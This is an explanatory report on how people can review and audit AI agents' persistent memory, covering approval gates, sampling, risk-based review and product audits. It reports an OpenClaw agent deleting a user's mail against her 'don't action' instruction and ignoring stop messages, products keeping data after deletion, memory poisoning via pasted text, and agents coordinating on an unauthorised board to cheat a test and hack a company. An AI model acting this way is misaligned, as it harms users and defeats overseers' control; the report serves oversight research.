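*memorywire*, the proposed common format for memory operations, puts the decision at the moment of writing. Suppose the office assistant wants to store the lesson "pay suppliers within the hour":

1. The agent sends the entry with a mark that it needs approval. A policy can also require approval for certain kinds of entry.
2. The software stores the entry with a special value that hides it from every search, so the agent can't retrieve it yet.
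3. The software compares the proposal with the current memory and shows a reviewer the difference, along with the agent's reason if it gave one.
4. The reviewer approves the entry, rejects it, or reconciles it with an older one, for example by merging the two.
5. If the reviewer approves, the software removes the special value and the entry becomes searchable. If not, the software deletes it. In both cases it logs who decided.

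Deletions and merges can go through the same gate, but expiry bypasses it by default. An expiry policy can remove entries that the agent hasn't retrieved for a set number of days, which could easily include a rule that matters in one task out of a thousand. The gate is also off by default. When it is on, it delays updates because the agent keeps using the old memory until someone decides. If the sales meeting moves from Tuesday to Wednesday while the manager is on holiday, the assistant will keep telling people that it's on Tuesday.

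Nobody has yet tested this gate with users. *memorywire* announces a study with 10 to 20 operators, whose main measure is whether the gate makes review faster than approving everything blindly. Speed seems the wrong thing to measure, because blind approval takes almost no time and an overseer needs to know how many harmful entries each method lets through.

In *SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent reviews and corrects its own memory without human involvement. The agent receives the full conversation history as a read-only database and an empty workspace for its memory. It searches the history and writes entries with a reason for each. It then calls review tools that look for missing sources, outdated facts, contradictions and overly broad summaries, and revises the memory in response. The agent can also write test questions to check whether its notes would help answer them.

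SelfMem works well as a way to build memory. On BEAM, a benchmark with 2,000 questions about long conversations, it scored 0.454 out of 1 when the conversations were a million tokens long. The best competing method, plain retrieval, scored about 0.32. Building and using SelfMem's memory cost about $2, compared with nearly $19 for Mem0, a widely used memory system that scored 0.292.

A self-reviewing agent can check every entry against the record at any time, and people can check the read-only history too. But the model that wrote a misleading entry also judges it, and nobody else has a chance to reject its changes. The history can show that a manager once banned outside mail, but not whether she still wants the ban. BEAM scores answers to questions about a fixed history, so it doesn't show how reliable such a memory would be while an agent acts on it for months. A sensible combination would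 have the agent discard unsupported entries before sending the rest to a person, as long as the agent's review can't remove a standing rule.

### Reviewing 200 writes a day

Whether a person can review every change an agent makes to its memory depends on how many it makes. If the office assistant makes 200 changes a day and each takes 20 seconds to review, the reviews take about 67 minutes a day. That is feasible for one important agent but not for ten. Twenty seconds is also too short to look up where an entry came from.

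The manager could instead check a random 10% of the changes, which takes under seven minutes. If five of the 200 are harmful, the probability that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

On average, the daily sample includes 0.5 harmful changes and misses 4.5. Over a working week with 25 harmful changes, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 93%. Random checks can therefore show fairly quickly that something is wrong with how an agent writes its memory, but they're a poor way to stop a particular bad edit.

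Both calculations assume that the manager recognises every harmful change she reads. If she recognises 70% of them, her daily chance of catching one in the sample falls to 30%. Even if she reads all 200 changes, she will catch all five harmful ones only about one day in six.

### When approval becomes a habit

The main objection to approval gates is that people stop reading what they approve. After 150 harmless changes in a day, a manager clicks "approve" out of habit, and the gate then records who approved a mistake but does little to prevent it. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, warn that people overseeing an agent may become complacent or distracted, and that an agent might learn to nudge users towards approval.

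Feng and colleagues didn't measure either effect, and the *MemoSync* trial doesn't settle the question. Two hours is too short for boredom to set in, and one would expect an unchanged workload whether reviewers were careful or careless. A direct test would mix harmful proposals with harmless ones and compare how many of the harmful ones people approve in the first week and in the tenth.

*memorywire* offers one way to reduce the number of decisions. After a reviewer has decided the same way about a kind of change a set number of times, the software can start to allow that kind automatically, while still logging each case. This can let rare faults through. If 1% of tidying edits are harmful, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 are all harmless. With a threshold of 20, the software would then allow later edits without review, and the 21st could be the one that drops the rule about outside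 mail.

*Review by risk.* Review is safer when reviewers spend their time on the entries where a mistake would do the most damage. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) offers a useful way to sort entries by how widely they affect the agent's work. Facts affect only the tasks that use them, and skills affect one kind of task. Preferences and values, such as "never book overnight flights", affect many different tasks, so an error in one of them spreads furthest. The paper also proposes applying a correction at the narrowest scope that explains it and widening it only after repeated, independent evidence, so that one complaint about a spreadsheet would not become a rule for the whole company.

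Suppose a program flags 30 of the day's 200 changes because they touch a rule, a payment or a deletion, and these include four of the five harmful ones. The manager can spend a full minute on each and finish in half an hour, with a chance to catch four harmful changes instead of an average of 0.5. The program will miss entries that look trivial, like the note about skimming novels that affected work on a product catalogue, and notes that are harmless alone but mislead the agent in combination, so she should also sample the other 170 changes now and then.

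Users can also make one decision in advance that covers many future changes to memory. For *What should AI forget?* (2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues collected 179 cases from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the cases into 15 categories, including health, finances and negative self-image. Users of their system, FENCE, choose once which categories to keep out of memory. A classifier then checks each message, and if it finds a protected topic, the whole conversation stays out of persistent memory unless the user overrides the decision.

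Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system. With the ordinary system, only three found the memory settings on their own, and seven asked the assistant to forget. With FENCE, the median rating for how well they understood the system's memory rose from 3.5 to 4.5, and for trust from 3 to 4. The reduction in mental effort was too small to be reliable. The ratings are first impressions from a session of about an hour, and people can trust a system that makes mistakes.

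In a test with 1,300 messages, FENCE's classifier found 82% of the sensitive topics, and 68% of its flags were correct. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94%, but about the same share of its flags were wrong. Participants objected to excluding whole conversations, since a long chat may contain months of unrelated information. If somebody tells the office assistant that Ms Lindt is on sick leave and that Mr Weber will approve invoices until March, FENCE might classify the conversation as health information, and the assistant would then forget who approves the invoices.

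Xu and colleagues designed their policies to keep private facts out, but a company could write similar policies for edits. For example, a policy could allow any change to a meeting time but require the manager's consent to change a rule. Feng and colleagues propose that rules set by users should override any setting that lets an agent approve its own actions. An error in a policy repeats in every case the policy covers, without anyone being asked again.

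*Alerts when rules change.* The program that checks whether marked rules are still there word for word can also notify the manager when one changes. Changes to meeting times and formatting notes don't trigger alerts, so alerts stay rare and people have less reason to ignore them. The program has to compare each rule's scope as well as its wording. In MemoSync, if somebody moves a rule from the project to the current session, it keeps its text but stops applying when the session ends. A new entry that undermines a rule without changing it, such as "customers who ask for prices expect an answer the same day", won't trigger an alert, though reviewing new entries by risk might catch it.

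### Memory that a reviewer cannot read

All of these methods depend on memories being written in sentences that people can read. Ai defines agent memory more broadly, as any information outside the current model call that the system can write and later use. This includes the model's own weights if developers update them after release. Comparing two sets of weights would show millions of changed numbers but no rule that a person could recognise, so reviewers would have to test the agent's behaviour instead. Ai insists that people must still be able to delete what an agent has learned about them in this form, but leaves open what a guarantee of deletion would then mean.

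Many systems also convert each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use these vectors to search the memory. The model in *memorywire*'s tests produces 384 numbers per entry. A reviewer can read an entry if the system keeps the original text, but can't tell from that text which future requests will retrieve it. If the system keeps only the vector, the reviewer can't read the entry either.

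Even when a sentence is plain, a reader may not be able to predict how a model will use it. Ai describes a 2024 experiment in which a model answered questions using retrieved passages. Passages that seemed highly relevant but lacked the answer made the model less accurate, while adding random passages improved its accuracy by up to 35% in some set-ups. A reviewer relying on common sense would have kept the seemingly relevant passages and deleted the random ones.

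In MemoSync, people mainly review a short summary of each entry, while the agent can also load a longer description. Users can open the description, but a hurried user will approve an entry after reading only the summary. MemoSync also shows users a model's prediction of how the agent will use an entry, which is helpful but could be wrong.

A better preview would be a small retest that shows the reviewer what the agent does with and without the new entry. Ai points out that such comparisons are practical with agents because one can replay the same task with a different memory, which is rarely possible with a person. For the lesson about paying suppliers within the hour, the preview might show that the assistant now pays a 6,000-euro invoice instead of asking Ms Lindt. The manager would then judge what the assistant does, though each review would take extra computing time.

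### Proposed and existing requirements

Companies may have little reason to keep such controls prominent. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and propose that regulators require memory that users can inspect and edit, with easy-to-find controls. They worry that developers would otherwise bury the controls in a settings menu, or remove them for convenience or because of market pressure. In the FENCE trial, 12 of 15 people didn't find the ordinary memory settings, which suggests that the first worry is reasonable. Feng and colleagues also recommend testing how any required design affects users, since interface rules can backfire.

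The EU AI Act already contains general duties of this kind for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Neither article mentions memory that an agent writes for itself, but an overseer would struggle to explain a change in the system's behavior if the log left out changes to its memory. An assistant that only sends reports and pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

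The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July has postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

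## Incidents and audits in deployed systems

Until such duties take effect, outsiders depend on what users, independent researchers and developers choose to publish about memory faults in products. In February 2026, for example, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had begun deleting the mail in her inbox. She said she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her post drew nearly 10 million views.

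### The OpenClaw inbox case

Yue ran OpenClaw, the same open-source agent that Liu and colleagues sent to Moltbook, on a Mac mini. For weeks she had tried it on a small test inbox, her "toy inbox", and it had worked well. She then gave it her real inbox. According to her posts, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, she asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

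The agent deleted mail anyway. A screenshot shows it issuing one command after another, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible, since compaction had the same effect in some sessions of Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment. Compaction would also explain the weeks of success, because a small inbox may never fill the context window. If so, Yue could have run a much longer trial without testing compaction.

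However, this explanation rests on her account alone. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet could not independently verify what happened, and suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue thought she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" after deleting every one she could find in the agent's files. If so, the failure would have resulted from both the old instruction that remained and the loss of the new one. An investigator would need the summary that OpenClaw wrote and the exact text in its context window when it issued the first deletion to decide between these explanations.

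Compaction is also a poor explanation for the failed stop messages, because a summary of older history is unlikely to have removed messages that were new and short. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of commands. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they are right, her extra words may have kept it from working. Either way, restoring the lost instruction would not have fixed this separate fault.

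When Yue asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had violated her instruction and had now written a hard rule into its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware points out that the original instruction was only in the chat, whereas text in the agent's memory file survives compaction. However, Chen's tests of memory entries suggest that the rule helps only if the harness reloads the file after compaction, and the agent can still remove it.

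Published accounts disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agents deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, puts the figure at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete mail. All of these accounts rely on Yue's own posts, so they don't corroborate one another. The screenshot shows commands to move mail to the trash, so she may have been able to recover much of it.

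If Yue's account is right, the case shows that an agent can lose an instruction and then damage real mail outside a laboratory, but not how often this happens. Her job made the story newsworthy, and most people whose agents delete something don't get an article about it. If a summary drops a rule and the agent happens not to break it, the user probably won't notice.

The researcher Kate Crawford soon discussed the case on the main stage of a technology congress in Barcelona, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. She called for audits that follow an agent's work from end to end and show what went wrong and who is responsible. Without such audits, she argued, companies can simply blame the algorithm.

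### A companion whose memory never consolidated

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion agent they had built that starts conversations on the messaging service Slack. Nine of their colleagues used it for about a month. Lita kept three kinds of persistent memory: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and first-person notes about how Lita itself was changing.

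In the design, the harness would consolidate the observations and the notes about Lita over time. Each new entry would start with a confidence of 0.3. If it matched an older entry, the harness would merge the two and raise the confidence by 0.1. A contradiction would lower it by 0.15, and an entry that reached 0.7 would count as settled. Once a week, a further step would condense the notes about Lita into a short narrative.

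In 586 writes to the two stores, the program merged nothing, and every confidence value stayed at 0.3. To find matches, it split entries into words at the spaces and required three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each entry as one long word and could never find a match. The weekly step was in the design, but the running code never called it.

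The failure also changed what Lita forgot. When a store was full, the harness removed the entry with the lowest confidence, and since all were equal, it removed the oldest. Of 402 observations about users, 106 remained at the end. The store kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the quietest, and Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that such a store loses the most about its most engaged users. Part of this pattern comes from the limit of 12 observations per user. Even if merging had worked, the store would have kept a smaller share of separate entries for someone who prompted 61 than for someone who prompted 15, though a merged entry would have preserved more.

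Afterwards, the participants rated statements about Lita, some of them drawn from its notes about itself. Ikeda and Ishikawa then compared the ratings with the logs and the code. The percentages below are average ratings, with 50% as the neutral midpoint:

| Claim about Lita | Participants' rating | What the logs and code show |
|---|---|---|
| It is sensitive to sound | 72% | Words about sound in 18% of its unprompted messages, against 3.5% of users' messages |
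| It remembered earlier conversations | 67% | All 253 facts kept, and 39 retrieved more than once |
| It understood my interests | 50% | Observations never merged, and 74% of them discarded |
| Its conversations changed it | 1 of 9 agreed | Consolidation never ran |

Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that users can check claims about an agent's behaviour from its messages, and claims about a relationship from their own experience. Claims about what happens inside the memory are harder to check. A user notices when Lita recalls last week's conversation, but isn't told when it discards an observation. Participants could list the memory's current contents with a command, but the list didn't show earlier contents.

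Ikeda and Ishikawa also suspect that users who see an agent recall facts give it credit for other kinds of memory that aren't working. The ratings are weak evidence for this. A score of 50% is neutral, and eight of nine participants didn't endorse the claim that Lita had changed. The questionnaire was anonymous, so nobody could test whether the people whose observations Lita discarded answered differently. They acknowledge that they argued for this reading but did not measure it.

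The researchers' own work provides better evidence that reading a memory isn't enough. In April 2026, Ikeda, who helped build the system, prepared the questionnaire's statements from a copy of Lita's notes and checked them against a fresh copy a few days later, but didn't notice that the notes had never been consolidated. The audit revealed the fault four months later. A daily count of merges would have exposed it in the first week.

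The researchers then replayed the notes about Lita with a language model deciding whether each new note added anything. It merged 47 of the 184, and only two entries reached 0.7. To check the model, two members of the team separately judged 100 pairs of notes. One marked 36 pairs as redundant and the other 24, but only nine pairs were marked by both, about as many as random choices would produce. This is a problem for any approval gate that asks a person to confirm merges, since the outcome may depend on who is on duty. Lita's notes were unusually vague reflections on things like a washing machine and the thickness of soba broth. People would probably agree more often about two entries on a meeting time.

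### Stored facts that users cannot see

Outside researchers usually have no access to a commercial product's logs or code and must work from its interface and responses. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Microsoft Copilot in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes such as a medical condition, an income and a mother's maiden name. They chose rare values so that a correct answer would be unlikely to come from the model's general knowledge.

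The audit of persistent memory worked as follows:

1. A program revealed the attributes to each product during ordinary tasks, without asking it to remember anything.
2. The researchers deleted the chat history but left the product's persistent memory in place.
3. They recorded which attributes appeared on the page where users can view their memory.
4. They asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?"
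5. They asked about each attribute by name.

They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up in any of the last three steps. Converted from percentages, these are the numbers of attributes out of 83:

| Product | Shown on the memory page | Given in answer to a general question | Given when asked by name | Found by any of these methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
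| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

The abstract describes the gap as about 20%, which makes it sound smaller than it is. That figure is the average difference, in percentage points of all 83 attributes, between what the memory page showed and what the questions by name revealed. The memory pages showed only about 42% of what the researchers found by any method. Claude's page was the most complete, while Gemini's and Copilot's showed nothing.

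Asking a product what it remembers reveals less than inspecting its memory directly. In answer to a general question, Claude gave only 5 of 26 attributes, and ChatGPT gave 26 of 67. To find out by asking whether a particular fact is in memory, an overseer has to ask about that fact, and so has to suspect in advance that it might be there.

A correct answer shows that the information still existed somewhere, but not where it was stored. If a company hadn't finished erasing the deleted conversations, its product could give the same answers as one with a hidden memory store. Some attributes, such as gender or country, are also easy to guess. Jarin and colleagues don't report asking the same questions from an account that had never received the facts, which would have shown how many correct answers came from guessing. Guessing probably doesn't explain correct answers about a rare illness or someone's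 maiden name.

They then deleted the persistent memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. Claude's share of correct answers to questions by name fell from 10.1% to 0.6%, and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero. ChatGPT's share fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and its answers still included a bowel disease and drug use. Copilot's share barely fell, from 24.8% to 23.8%.

In a second set of tests, the facts arrived in pasted text, such as an email, that contained phrases like "remember this". After deletion, Copilot's share of correct answers fell from 33.3% to 1.9%, whereas in the first set it had kept almost everything. Deletion may have failed on one occasion, or the way the facts arrived may have made a difference. With only two invented people in the tests, it's difficult to say.

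Pasted text also led the products to store more attributes, although the user had only asked for help with the text, such as a summary or a rewrite. The average rose from 41 to 48, and Copilot's rose from 33 to 54. An office assistant that behaved like these products might save a sentence from a supplier's email such as "Remember that our invoices need no approval". In a separate proof of concept, Gemini emailed 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient.

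The study covers personal facts, so it doesn't show whether these products keep or lose rules. But a person can't approve, correct or roll back an entry that the product doesn't display. Jarin and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to disclose all stored information about a user that can influence an agent's later behaviour. They also want deletion to mean that the information no longer appears in the agent's answers or actions.

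### Memories that cite their evidence

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from the Microsoft assistant in the audit, has agents that check stored memories before using them. GitHub described the system in January 2026 in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. When an agent discovers something that seems useful for later tasks, it saves an entry with a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to specific lines of code. In GitHub's example, a version number has to match across three files, so the entry cites the relevant line in each.

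At the start of a session, the harness loads the most recent memories for the project. The agent is instructed to open the cited lines before relying on an entry. If the lines don't exist or contradict the entry, the agent is encouraged to save a corrected version. If the lines support the entry and it proves useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. GitHub considered having a separate service clean up the whole memory in advance, but thought it would be too complex and expensive. It reasoned that finding the right information is hard, but checking it takes only a few quick reads.

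To test the checks, GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or non-existent lines. It reports that the agents found and corrected the errors in all test cases, but gives no number of cases. The number matters, because a perfect score on a small test says little about rare failures. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as

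1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. That is about 14% for 20 cases and 1% for 300.

These planted memories were also the easiest kind to catch, since an agent only had to open the cited line to see that something was wrong. A lesson can be false even when its citation is accurate. For example, the office assistant could cite the two complaints from the sales team to support "send reports as PDF". Both complaints are real, but the lesson is wrong for the accountants. GitHub doesn't report a test with false memories of this kind.

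Checking citations also doesn't help when an agent has lost a rule, because the citation is gone too. GitHub's practice of loading the most recent entries could even hide rules that are still in the store. An entry gets a new date when agents use it, so a rule that matters in only one task out of a thousand may become too old for the harness to load.

GitHub tested memory with real developers, who merged 90% of the code changes its coding agent proposed with memory and 83% without. Feedback on its code reviewer's comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001, so chance is very unlikely to explain the differences. These results are good evidence that the memory is useful, but they don't show that its entries are true, because a code change based on a false memory would still count as a success if a developer accepted it.

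Citations may be most useful to human reviewers. A reviewer can click once to see the line that supposedly supports an entry, which takes far less time than searching the raw record. The citation for a rule about conduct could point to the message in which a manager gave the rule.

### Comparing incidents, audits and developers' tests

If an update removed the rule about outside mail from an office assistant's memory file, an incident report would appear only if the assistant then sent something damaging and somebody disclosed it. An outside auditor could find the problem earlier by asking the assistant to send a price list to an invented customer. If the assistant sent it, the auditor would know that the assistant was unsafe, but not whether the rule was missing from the file, absent from the context window or ignored. The company running the assistant could search the file's history for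 the edit if it had kept one and had a reason to look.

Published incidents give a distorted picture of memory failures. Yue noticed hers within minutes because mail was disappearing in front of her. Lita's memory failed for the whole deployment without doing anything that a user would report, so an incident database would never have included it. Published incidents are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test, but counting them can't show which kinds are most common.

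Outside auditors ask the same questions about several products, so they can make comparisons that no single developer is likely to publish. Their results can go out of date quickly. Perplexity and Meta AI dropped their long-term memory features while Jarin and colleagues were preparing their study, and the other companies may have changed theirs since July.

Developers have the best access, since they can read the logs and run trials with real users. They also choose what to test and what to publish. GitHub's account is favourable throughout, but Ikeda and Ishikawa used the same kind of access to expose a fault in their own system. They recommend that developers routinely report how many entries an agent wrote, how many it merged and how many survived. Outsiders could use these figures to spot a memory that never consolidates, but not to detect the loss of a single important rule.

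All of these methods can also miss a memory that nobody knows exists. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how some of them went on to hack the company Hugging Face. The board was a shared record outside any approved memory, so a reviewer who read only the agents' official notes would have missed it.
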